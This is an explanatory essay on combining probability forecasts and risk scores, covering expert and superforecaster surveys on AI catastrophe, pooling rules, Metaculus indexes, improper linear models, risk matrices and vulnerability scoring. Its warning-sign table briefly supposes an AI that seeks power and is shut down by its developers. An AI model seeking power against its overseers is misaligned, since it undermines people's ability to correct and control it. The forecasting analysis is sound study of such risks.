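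A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked why a warning shot would raise the experts' estimates, since it might shock governments into action. The institute replied that the sample was very small, and that people may not expect a strong response to the event in the question, AI shutting many people out of basic services. In another of its studies, a group of worried participants that overlapped with these experts would have become *less* worried after a series of incidents that killed many people.

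### Four warning signs at once

The superforecasters answered an extra survey about combinations of four signs:

| Warning sign | Average P(c) | Average relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of their money, elections or other basic services | 16% | 13.4 |
| By 2030, experts judge that extinction-level pathogens are possible and will be fairly cheap to make | 39% | 1.9 |
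| By 2050, AI kills over a million people without anyone intending it, and the response is ineffective | 6% | 23.2 |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI after it seeks power | 38% | 2.4 |

Suppose all four pieces of evidence appear. Someone who treats them as separate might multiply their relative risks, which gives 13.4 × 1.9 × 23.2 × 2.4, or about 1,400. With a starting probability of 0.25%, the result is about 350%, which is impossible. Converting each relative risk to a likelihood ratio first keeps the answer below 100%, but it is still 80%. Adding the excess risks instead (12.4 + 0.9 + 22.2 + 1.4), plus 1 for the starting risk, gives about 38 times the starting probability, or 9.5%.

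For each of the 16 combinations of signs appearing or not, seven superforecasters gave their own estimates of how likely the combination was and how likely extinction would be if it occurred.

| Signs that appear | Relative risks multiplied | Excesses added | Superforecasters' joint answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap pathogens and a million deaths | 44 | 24 | 6.6 |
| All four | About 1,400 | 38 | 10.7 |

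Overlap plausibly explains much of the gap. All four signs are partly evidence that AI is powerful and people handle it badly. Someone who has just learned that AI killed a million people would be less surprised to hear that an AI had sought power.

But overlap can't be the whole explanation, because 10.7 is lower than the 23.2 for the million deaths alone, and adding three more warning signs shouldn't make that news less alarming. Part of the difference arises because the joint answers date from months later, when two people had raised their estimates of extinction, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The average was then 0.94%. Starting from 0.94%, the relative risk can't exceed about 106, because the probability can't exceed 100%. A relative risk of 1,400 is impossible in either survey, and 10.7 and 38 aren't directly comparable because they are multiples of different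 starting points. In percentages, the joint answer is about 10%, which happens to be close to the 9.5% from adding the excesses in the earlier survey. Adding them from the newer average would give 36%.

The two surveys also used different averages. The 13.4 and the 23.2 are averages of each person's relative risk, so one person can dominate them. One superforecaster gave the loss of basic services a 0.5% chance, but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That 100-fold increase contributes 12.5 of the 13.4, and the other seven people had an average relative risk of about 1. The 10.7 comes from averaging the probabilities before dividing, which gives the most weight to people who thought extinction more likely, such as the one at 4.2%.

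The answers also varied over time. Based on the same outlier's answers, the question about basic services had 1.8% of the maximum value of information in the one-minute round and 25% in the main survey two months later. Across all the 2030 questions, the correlation between people's scores in the two rounds was close to zero, though it was very high for the 2050 questions. The study gives good reason to distrust multiplication, but it doesn't show how large a discount for overlap a keeper should use.

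### When averages of coherent answers are incoherent

No one could consistently hold all the averages in the table of warning signs. Extinction together with a warning sign can't be more likely than extinction, so P(U|c) × P(c) can't exceed P(U). This means the relative risk, P(U|c)/P(U), times P(c) can't exceed 1. For the loss of basic services, that product is 13.4 × 0.16 = 2.1. Someone who held both averages and had a P(U) of 0.25% would have to assign extinction a probability of −0.3% if the sign didn't appear.

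The superforecasters' individual final answers followed the rule. Many had trouble with it at first, but the survey checked their answers and prompted them to revise any that broke it. For the outlier, the relative risk times P(c) is 100 × 0.005 = 0.5, which is allowed. The other seven gave the sign an average chance of 18% and had an average relative risk of about 1, so a typical product for them is around 0.2. Only the averages break the rule, because the average relative risk comes almost entirely from the one person who thought the sign very unlikely, while the average P(c) comes almost entirely from the other seven.

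The survey of combinations avoided this contradiction. Each person's probabilities for the 16 combinations had to add up to 100%. McCaslin and colleagues averaged people's probabilities for each combination and their estimates of the chance of extinction within it, then used the law of total probability to calculate the overall chance of extinction from those averages. The result may not match any one person's opinion, but its probabilities are consistent with each other.

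## What does an average of forecasts measure?

Forecasts can be averaged over people or over questions. The expert panel LEAP asks many people the same question and reports one figure for the group, which estimates how likely an event is. Metaculus's indexes average the forecasts for several questions, and the result is the expected value of a score.

### Two ways to pool opinions

*Pooling* means combining several people's probabilities for the same event into one. The simplest method is the *linear pool*, the same kind of weighted average as a composite index:

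pooled p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The *geometric mean of odds* is the weighted geometric mean, applied to the forecasters' odds:

pooled odds = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ

Taking logarithms turns this into an average of log-odds, so statisticians also call it the *logarithmic pool*.

Take two forecasters with equal weights, one at 10% and the other at 50%. The linear pool is 30%. Their odds are 1/9 and 1, so the geometric mean is √(1/9) = 1/3, which is 25%. Now some news arrives with a likelihood ratio of 4, and both forecasters accept that ratio. We can pool their old forecasts and update the result, or let each of them update and then pool:

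| Rule | Before the news | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 30% | 63% | 55% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 25% | 57% | 57% |

With the linear pool, the two procedures differ by 8 points because the news is also evidence about which forecaster to trust. Suppose the news had an 80% chance of appearing if the outcome is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. The forecaster at 10% gave the news a 26% chance of appearing, and the forecaster at 50% gave it a 50% chance. If we treat the two forecasters as rival scenarios, Bayes' theorem moves their weights from 50% each to 34% and 66%. Their updated forecasts are 31% and 80%, which average to 63% with the new weights. Updating first and then averaging with the old weights gives 55%.

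The geometric mean of odds avoids the problem. The news multiplies each forecaster's odds by 4, so it multiplies the pooled odds by 4^w₁ × 4^w₂, which is 4 when the weights add up to 1. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, call a rule with this property *externally Bayesian*, a term they credit to Madansky in 1964. Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, had proved that, under certain technical conditions, the logarithmic pool is the only formula with this property. The keeper of a tracker can therefore apply a likelihood ratio to the group's published figure without asking the forecasters again.

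### What the logarithmic pool gives up

Suppose two forecasters consider who will be the first to lose control of a powerful AI system:

| | American company | Chinese company | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster X | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Forecaster Y | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Linear pool | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Logarithmic pool | 22% | 22% | 56% |

With three outcomes, the logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results to total 100%. Both forecasters think there is a 50% chance that somebody loses control, but the logarithmic pool gives 44%. If we had asked them only whether somebody would lose control, the same rule would have given 50%. The linear pool gives 50% either way, because adding up the outcomes' probabilities before pooling gives the same answer as adding them up afterwards. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*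 (2013) calls this the marginalization property.

According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), no formula has both properties, except one that copies a single member's forecast, which isn't really pooling. The paper also reports that the statistician Dennis Lindley and others thought people shouldn't worry much about these inconsistencies, because a pooled forecast isn't any one person's belief and needn't behave like one. Lindley proposed instead that a single decision-maker treat the experts' opinions as evidence and update on them. That is sound in theory, but the decision-maker would have to judge how likely each combination of opinions is, including how much the experts rely on the same information.

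The two pools also treat extreme forecasts very differently. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of forecasts of 0.1% and 50%, whose logarithmic pool is about 3%. The linear pool of the same forecasts is 25%. Forecasts of extinction from AI are often this far apart. In the Conditional Trees study, the superforecasters started at 0.25% on average and the experts at 17%. Weighting the two groups equally gives 8.6% with the linear pool and 2.2% with the logarithmic pool.

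Either pool can seem reasonable here. Someone who thinks one of the two groups is right, but doesn't know which, should use the linear pool. A forecaster who says 0.001% without much thought can lower the logarithmic pool a lot, and one who says exactly 0% makes it zero. In the linear pool, however, one careless answer of 50% can account for most of the average.

### Why averages are underconfident

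A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated, because the average is too close to the middle.

Suppose an outcome has a prior of 50%, and two forecasters each see a separate clue that points the right way 80% of the time. Each forecaster will say 80% or 20%, and each is calibrated. If both say 80%, the average is 80%. But two independent clues, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, give odds of 16 to 1, so the outcome happens in 94% of such cases.

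The general argument is short. Write y for the outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if not). For any calibrated forecast p, the covariance of p with y equals the variance of p. Let q be the plain average of two calibrated forecasts p₁ and p₂. Then

cov(q, y) = [var(p₁) + var(p₂)]/2

var(q) = [var(p₁) + var(p₂) + 2 cov(p₁, p₂)]/4

cov(q, y) − var(q) = var(p₁ − p₂)/4

The last line is positive unless the two forecasters always agree, so q is not calibrated, and the outcomes differ by more than the averages do. In the example, the averages of 20% and 80% are 60 points apart, while the true frequencies of 6% and 94% are 88 points apart.

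Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is to keep the linear pool but pass the result through a curve fitted to past forecasts and outcomes.

The size of the correction depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, which no pooling rule can tell from the forecasts alone. Suppose two people share a prior of 10%, and each has moved to 25% after reading a worrying audit with a likelihood ratio of 3. If they read the same audit, the right answer is 25%. If they read two independent audits, it is 50%. The linear and logarithmic pools give 25% in both cases. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that the logarithmic pool averages the forecasters' evidence and asks why anyone should average it, since independent evidence ought to add up. According to *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026), Dietrich and List answered that the geometric rule suits information everybody shares,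 and a multiplicative rule suits information each person holds privately. The multiplicative rule here is

pooled odds = prior odds × (o₁/prior odds) × (o₂/prior odds)

which gives 1/9 × 3 × 3 = 1, or 50%.

### Extremising

Forecasters usually share some of their information and not the rest, so the best answer often lies between these two rules. *Extremising* is a practical way to get there. It raises the pooled odds to a power a greater than 1, which pushes the probability away from 50%:

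| Pooled forecast | a = 1.5 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 84% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 0.29% | 0.04% |

Much of the evidence for extremising comes from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) used two years of the project's forecasts, made by more than 2,300 people about 166 international political events. Its model corrects for bias, accounts for forecasters' self-rated expertise, and lets their opinions change between infrequent updates. The combined forecasts were sharp, meaning close to 0% or 100%, and well calibrated, even on data not used to fit the model.

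Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, credit Jonathan Baron and colleagues with two reasons why extremising works. The first is the private information just described, and the second is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Someone whose true opinion is 98% can err downwards by much more than upwards, so random errors pull the average towards the middle.

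Extremising is risky for a rare catastrophe because it assumes that the forecasters' evidence moved them away from 50%. Suppose two people start from a shared prior of 0.5% and each moves to 2% for independent reasons. Squaring the odds lowers the pooled 2% to 0.04%, even though both people's evidence raised their estimates. The multiplicative rule gives 7.7%. The Good Judgment Project could fit its corrections to political questions that had been answered, but nobody has a set of answered questions about AI catastrophes from which to learn the right power, or even whether the correction should raise or lower the average.

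An extremised pool also isn't externally Bayesian, since its weights add up to a and not to 1. With a = 2, the forecasters at 10% and 50% have a pooled forecast of 10%, and updating that on the news, with its likelihood ratio of 4, raises it to 31%. If the forecasters update before their forecasts are pooled, the result is 64%, because extremising squares the likelihood ratio too. A headline that everybody has read is shared information, and extremising with a = 2 counts it twice. It would be better to extremise the forecasts people held before the headline and then apply its likelihood ratio once.

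### Which rule forecasts best?

Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, compared many pooling methods on three datasets. Most performed about equally well, and most of them beat both the plain average and the median, the middle forecast when all are put in order. Other comparisons disagree about which of those two simple rules is better. This table shows Brier scores, where lower is better:

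| Forecasters | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, about 8 per question | 0.1123 | 0.1110 |
| The public, about 49 per question | 0.1586 | 0.1450 |
| 15 AI models on 94 questions | 0.313 | 0.343 |

The first two rows come from *AIA Forecaster* (2025) and the last from Douven's *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026). Taking the median helps most with the public's forecasts, perhaps because extreme answers have little effect on it, but it makes little difference with superforecasters' forecasts.

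The AI models in the last row couldn't search the internet, and Douven used only questions that were settled after their training data ended. The logarithmic pool did worse than the median, whereas it did very well in the tests that *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* cites. But answering 50% to every question gives a Brier score of 0.25, and every simple pool of these models did worse than that. The linear pool's pull towards the middle helps when forecasters are confidently wrong, and Douven's results may show little more than that. A logistic regression that learned the models' weights from 160 earlier questions scored 0.241, only slightly better than always answering 50%. It gave nine of the 15 models negative weights, so a high forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast.

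Peng and colleagues tested 1,121 pairs of AI forecasters to see how often a pair could match a single forecaster that was better than either member. The plain average did so for 6.2% of pairs and the geometric mean of odds for 4.6%. The geometric mean came within 5% of the better forecaster's score slightly more often (33.5% of pairs against 30.8%), so neither rule is clearly ahead. Learning the weights from past questions raised the success rate to 28.1% for the weighted form of the average (the linear pool), but only to 7.5% for the weighted form of the geometric mean (the logarithmic pool). The learned weights didn't have to add up to 1, so they could also correct forecasts that were consistently too high or too low.

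Another option is to pool the evidence instead of the forecasts. *LEAP* (2026), which is unrelated to the expert panel of the same name, has an AI model judge a likelihood for each item of evidence separately, then uses a formula to combine these with a prior. LEAP beat a linear pool of AI forecasts and roughly halved the calibration error.

### The LEAP panel's forecasts of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, people at AI companies and policy experts. It also surveys superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel with 339 experts.

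Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, LEAP asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the answers for worlds with slow and rapid AI progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives those without a scenario:

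| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | No scenario | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

Forecasts depend on the event as much as on the scenario. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050.

All these figures are medians. For a yes-or-no question and an odd number of people, the median is externally Bayesian, because the same person stays in the middle when everyone updates by the same likelihood ratio. But when probabilities must add up to 100%, their medians may not. If three people give three scenarios 60/30/10, 10/60/30 and 30/10/60, the median for each scenario is 30%, for a total of 90%. LEAP therefore uses averages when it asks people to divide 100% among scenarios. In 2025, its experts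 gave slow progress 28% and rapid progress 23% on average, leaving 49% for something in between.

Medians for different questions needn't be consistent with each other either, since the person in the middle may change from one question to the next. These medians happen to be consistent. Given the 2025 probabilities of the scenarios, the 2% for 2050 implies a risk of about 1.2% under moderate progress, which lies between the figures for slow and rapid progress.

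A median also doesn't show how far apart the forecasts are. If five experts put the risk at 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 50%, the median is 2%, the geometric mean of odds gives 2.5% and the linear pool gives 12.5%. If the expert at 50% moved to 3%, the median would still be 2%. Disagreement on LEAP is large. Across questions where experts could express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation came from differences between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. They also publish pooled distributions, which include both kinds of variation.

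The 2% for 2050 is the median expert estimate. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention might prefer the average, because the expected number of deaths depends on the high estimates too.

The Forecasting Research Institute also publishes forecasts by AI models on a dashboard called AIRO, which reports the unweighted median of four leading models. On 10 September 2026 the medians were 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, all higher than the experts' figures. The 2050 forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of four forecasts is the average of the middle two, so the average of all four was about 5.3%. Because the models were trained on much of the same text, their forecasts probably provide less information than four independent opinions.

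### Metaculus's indexes

Metaculus built its indexes, which average over several questions, to address questions that are too vague to forecast directly, such as whether the world will be ready for AGI. It lists three indexes, which cover AGI readiness (8 questions), the spread of AI (21) and threats to US democracy (40).

*Announcing Indexes* (Hickman, 2025) explains how Metaculus made the readiness index. At a workshop in November 2024, participants imagined that AGI would arrive in 2030 and that an oracle would answer three questions about the world just before it did. They discussed the suggested questions and narrowed them down, then each participant divided ten points among those that remained. This process produced eight questions. The two that tied for the most points were about laws requiring companies to follow their own safety policies, accept outside audits and be transparent,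 and about a public list of AI safety incidents.

Each question has a weight and a direction (whether a yes is good or bad news). Hickman writes that authors could base the weights on a measure such as value of information, but that the weights can also be "vibes-based", and hopes readers will disagree with them.

The index runs from −100 to 100. If p is the chance that a question turns out well, then

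index = 100 × [w₁(2p₁ − 1) + w₂(2p₂ − 1) + … + wₙ(2pₙ − 1)]

Once every question has an answer, each p is 0 or 1 and the index has a final score. Until then, the index equals the expected value of that score, however the questions are related, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. For example, a question with a weight of 20% and a probability of 30% contributes −8 points now. It will contribute +20 if it turns out well, a rise of 28 points, and −20 if it doesn't, a fall of 12. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes cancel out, so the index has no predictable drift, just like a coherent probability.

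This makes a Metaculus index more testable than a clock. In 2030 we'll be able to check the earlier readings against its final value, but not whether a final score of, say, 40 means that the world was ready.

The reading can't be converted into a probability of readiness either. Suppose being ready requires two conditions, good laws and good safety research, and each has a 50% chance and half of the weight:

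| Link between the conditions | Index now | Final index | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| They always come together | 0 | 100 or −100, equally likely | 50% |
| They are independent | 0 | 100 (25%), 0 (50%) or −100 (25%) | 25% |
| One always rules out the other | 0 | Always 0 | 0% |

The index is 0 in every row, while the chance of being ready ranges from 0% to 50%. In general, the chance that both conditions hold is at most the smaller of the two probabilities and at least their sum minus 1.

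The range widens as conditions are added. If all eight questions stood at 80%, the index would be 60, which looks encouraging, but the chance that all eight turn out well could be anything from 0% to 80%, and would be 17% if they were independent. Even at 90% each, with an index of 80, the chance would lie between 20% and 90%.

Rescaling the index to run from 0 to 100 doesn't help, because it produces a probability that few people want to know. A reading of 0 would become 50, which is the percent chance that a question turns out well if we pick one at random, with each question's chance of being picked in proportion to its weight.

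Hickman reports that participants argued about which questions were correlated and tried to choose ones that complemented each other. The formula doesn't reflect what they learned, because the index's expected value doesn't depend on those correlations. Metaculus could recover some of that information by asking forecasters for the probability that at least six of the eight questions turn out well, or that the index finishes above 50.

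The questions inside Metaculus' *AGI Readiness Index* also don't match the question in its title. The index asks whether we'll be prepared *if* AGI arrives in 2030, but the further question it announces is whether a global treaty on sharing the benefits of AI will exist before 2 January 2030, whether or not AGI arrives. Suppose a treaty has a 30% chance if AGI is about to arrive and a 5% chance otherwise, and AGI by 2030 has a 20% chance. Forecasters should then answer 10%, though the figure relevant to readiness is 30%. At a weight of 10%, the treaty question would contribute −8 points to the index instead of −4.

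## Do simple sums predict well anyway?

The faults of weighted sums would matter little if the sums predicted well, and there is good evidence that they often do. The best-known defence is the psychologist Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979).

### Improper linear models

A *proper linear model* is a weighted sum whose weights are chosen to predict past outcomes as closely as possible. The regressions behind medical point scores are an example. An *improper linear model* gets its weights in some other way, such as by intuition, at random or by making them all equal. CAIS's Risk Index, a plain average of six tests, is an improper linear model.

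In 1974 Dawes and Bernard Corrigan compared improper models with human judges on five tasks. In one, 29 clinical psychologists used questionnaire scores to judge which of 861 psychiatric patients were neurotic and which were psychotic. In two others, students at Illinois and at Oregon predicted the first-year grades of 90 graduate students from ten variables, such as test scores and peer ratings. In the fourth, judges predicted how Oregon's psychology faculty would later rate 111 graduate students, given an exam score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their college. In the last, a laboratory task, people estimated the value of ellipses from their size, shape and shade.

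The table shows the correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless:

| Task | Average judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
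| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | Not reported |

Equal weights beat the average judge every time. Weights of random size did at least as well as the judges, as long as each had the right sign. Only 5 of the 29 psychologists beat equal weights, and none of the Illinois students did. The comparison for faculty ratings is less reliable, because the admissions committee's ratings were usable for only 23 of the 111 students.

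Fitted weights beat equal weights only for the psychiatric patients. With few cases, fitting picks up chance patterns in the sample, and Dawes says it needs 15 to 20 cases per variable. There were 78 patients for each questionnaire score, but only 9 students for each variable used to predict grades.

Dawes and Corrigan wrote that the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to ...". Dawes's explanation is that people are good at choosing the variables but bad at combining them. In one study, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had coded did.

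Even a weighted sum fitted to an expert's own past judgements usually predicts better than the expert, probably because it applies the expert's policy consistently. A panel that sets a clock could try using such a formula in place of its own judgement, though IMD's five published settings are far too few to fit one to.

### Why the weights often matter little

Suppose two indicators, X and Y, are uncorrelated and on the same scale. X has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and Y has a correlation of 0.25. The correlation of the weighted sum with the outcome is then

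(0.5a + 0.25b)/√(a² + b²)

where a and b are the weights on X and Y:

| Weight on X | Weight on Y | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.56 (the best possible) |
| 1 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.45 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.18 |

Equal weights lose very little predictive power, and even swapping the two weights keeps most of it, but getting a sign wrong is much worse. Decision researchers call this insensitivity to the exact size of the weights a *flat maximum*.

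How much the choice of weights matters depends on how the indicators are correlated. If r is the correlation between X and Y, the correlation between the sums 2X + Y and X + 2Y is (4 + 5r)/(5 + 4r). This is 0.93 when r is 0.5, 0.80 when r is 0 (the example Dawes gives), 0.50 when r is −0.5, and 0 when r is −0.8. So when indicators are negatively correlated, two sensible-looking sets of weights can produce unrelated rankings.

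A simple sum can also approximate a formula that multiplies its inputs. The true value of the ellipses was ij + jk + ik, and equal weights still reached 0.97. This is a good reply to the objection that AI risks multiply, though it holds better for typical cases than for lopsided ones. The values 9, 9 and 0 have the same sum as 6, 6 and 6, but the formula gives 81 for the first set and 108 for the second. IMD's imagined AI, which is very clever but unable to act, is a lopsided case.

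### Ranking and level

A correlation doesn't change if we double every score or add 30 to all of them. Dawes's results therefore show that simple sums put cases in roughly the right order, which is all a university needs to fill its places. They don't show that sums give accurate probabilities, which need the right values as well as the right order.

A tally in log-odds can rank situations correctly and still give probabilities that are far off. Suppose ten conditionally independent warning signs each have a true likelihood ratio of 2, but the person keeping the tally gives each a ratio of 3. They will still rank any set of situations correctly, because the signs count equally either way. But if the prior is 0.1% and all ten signs appear, they will estimate a probability of 98%, when the correct one is 51%.

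### Risk matrices

Sometimes a simple score even ranks things in the wrong order. Many organisations rate hazards with a *risk matrix*, a grid of frequency categories against severity categories in which each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. Many matrices amount to adding a few points for frequency to a few points for severity.

In 2008 the risk analyst Tony Cox showed that such a matrix can do worse than chance when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare. In a small example along the same lines, the matrix has two categories on each side, divided at 50%. Severity is the share of a company's value that would be lost. A hazard is rated high if its probability and severity are both above 50%, low if both are below, and medium otherwise.

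| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 5% | 3.5% | Medium |
| B | 40% | 35% | 14% | Low |
| C | 10% | 65% | 6.5% | Medium |

Hazard B has the largest expected loss and the lowest rating. The same problem affects any hazards whose probability and severity add up to 75%. Those rated low have an expected loss above 12.5%, and those rated medium have one of 12.5% or less. So whenever two of these hazards get different ratings, the ratings put them in the wrong order, while a random choice would be right half the time. Adding the two percentages without categories would give all three hazards a score of 75. Adding the logarithms of the percentages would rank the hazards correctly.

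*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells a more practical example of Cox's. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the top frequency rating, but the one-ounce spills would be rated negligible in severity, so the ten-pound leak gets the higher overall rating. But the one-ounce spills add up to about 52 pounds a week.

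Cox's theorem about errors assumes a particular relation between frequency and severity, and he accepted that matrices can be very useful when the two rise together. Wolters Kluwer quotes his warning that the opposite pattern, in which more severe events are less frequent, may be common in practice. AI seems to follow that pattern, since the LEAP panel's median expert gave a smaller AI disaster by 2050 a 62% chance and a catastrophe 2%.

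### Severity scores and exploit predictions

Software security is one of the few fields where we can compare a severity score with a probability on thousands of real outcomes, because attackers either exploit a flaw or don't. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10, using features such as whether an attacker needs a password and how much damage an attack could do. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit the flaw within the next 30 days.

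*Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the number of security flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Security teams can't fix every flaw, so they need a good way to decide which to fix first.

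Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, tested both systems on the flaws that attackers tried to exploit in December 2022. *Effort* is the share of all flaws that a rule selects for fixing. *Coverage* is the share of exploited flaws that the rule selects, and *efficiency* is the share of selected flaws that were exploited.

| Rule | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
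|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 9.1 or more | About 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| EPSS version 3, same effort | About 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| CVSS of 9.7 or more | 13.7% | 32.3% | 6.5% |
| EPSS version 1, 20% or more | 2.9% | 31.1% | 43% |
| EPSS version 3, 36% or more | 3.5% | 67.8% | 78.5% |

CVSS did better than random selection, since fixing a random 15% of flaws would cover about 15% of the exploited ones. But EPSS did far better. Version 1 of EPSS was a logistic regression on 16 variables, which is a weighted sum in log-odds and simple enough for a spreadsheet. It caught about as many exploited flaws as CVSS with about a fifth of the effort. Much of the difference between CVSS and EPSS must therefore come from what the points measure and how the builders set them, rather than from whether the formula adds.

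A single well-chosen variable can be enough to predict well. If an organization fixed only the flaws that appear in Metasploit, a widely used hacking toolkit, 60.5% of its fixes would go to exploited flaws, though it would fix only 14.9% of all exploited flaws.

Likelihood ratios make the gap clearer. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, from the company that develops EPSS, compares fixing every flaw with a CVSS of 7 or more with an EPSS rule that has about the same coverage, 74.6%. The CVSS rule required fixing 50.7% of flaws, and the EPSS rule 6%. From these figures, a CVSS of 7 or more has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5, because roughly half of the flaws that nobody exploits also score that high. Being above the EPSS cut-off has a ratio of about 22. Starting from VulnCheck's 1.4%, a ratio of 1.5 gives 2.1%, and a ratio of 22 gives 24%. (The sources count exploitation in different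 ways, so these last two numbers are only illustrative.)

EPSS scores can also be used as probabilities. If a server has 20 flaws, each with an independent 2% chance of being tried, the chance that somebody tries at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. Severity scores can't be combined this way. Jacobs and colleagues found that the predicted probabilities matched the observed frequencies closely, with a Brier score of 0.0162. That score is low mostly because exploitation is rare, but giving every flaw the average chance of about 4% would have produced a score of 0.040.

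These tests come from people who build EPSS, and an independent test is less favorable to it. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) reconstructed each system's scores 30 days after a flaw's publication. They used each system to select 5% of the flaws, then counted how many of those the US cybersecurity agency CISA added to its list of known exploited flaws in the following 180 days. CISA listed 40 of the flaws published between mid-March and December 2025, of which EPSS caught 16 and CVSS caught 5. It listed 11 from early 2026, of which EPSS caught 3 and CVSS caught 4. Random selection would have caught about 2 in the first period and about 0.5 in the second.

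The early 2026 result rests on very few cases, and CISA's list isn't what EPSS tries to predict. The result also depends on how Martinuz and Ceravolo broke ties, because CVSS gives so many flaws the same score. In early 2026, 1,434 flaws were tied at 9.8 with only 589 places left, so CVSS could have caught anywhere from 1 to 5. In the 2025 group, the tie-breaking rule filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places. Cox found a similar problem in risk matrices, which often give very different hazards the same rating.

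EPSS scores also change with the news. One flaw published in December 2025 had an EPSS score of 3.5% after a week and 63.8% after a month. Over the same period its CVSS score fell from 9.9 to 8.8, which took it off the CVSS list. CISA listed it as exploited in March.

CVSS is meant to measure severity, so it's a little unfair to grade it as a forecast. A team that wants to minimize damage needs to know both the probability of an attack and the harm it would do. But many teams use CVSS alone to decide what to fix, and these tests are evidence against doing that. Readers make a similar mistake when they treat the level of an AI index as the probability of a catastrophe.

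Version 5 of EPSS came out in June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a rise from 0.514 to 0.633 on its measure of ranking quality, where random guessing scores about 0.025. The builders can keep improving it because, by their count, attackers exploit about 12,000 flaws every month.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence analysts have an additive rule for questions without such data. In Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed, the analyst makes a table with hypotheses along the top and evidence down the side, marks each item as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis, and favours the hypothesis with the fewest inconsistent marks. ACH is attractive because it makes people consider several explanations at once and gives no credit for evidence that fits all of them equally well.

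The marks leave out a lot, however. Take the suddenly withdrawn model again, and suppose that a dangerous discovery and a copyright lawsuit start out as equally likely explanations:

| Evidence | If discovery | If lawsuit | Likely ACH marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The withdrawal takes effect overnight | 70% | 30% | Consistent with both |
| Safety staff cancel their holidays | 60% | 25% | Consistent with both |
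| A newspaper mentions a copyright complaint | 15% | 40% | Inconsistent with discovery |

The tally is one inconsistent mark against discovery and none against the lawsuit, so ACH favours the lawsuit. If the items are conditionally independent, the likelihood ratios multiply to 2.3 × 2.4 × 0.375 = 2.1 in favour of discovery, which gives discovery a probability of 68%. The two items that favour discovery don't count in ACH because neither is surprising under the lawsuit.

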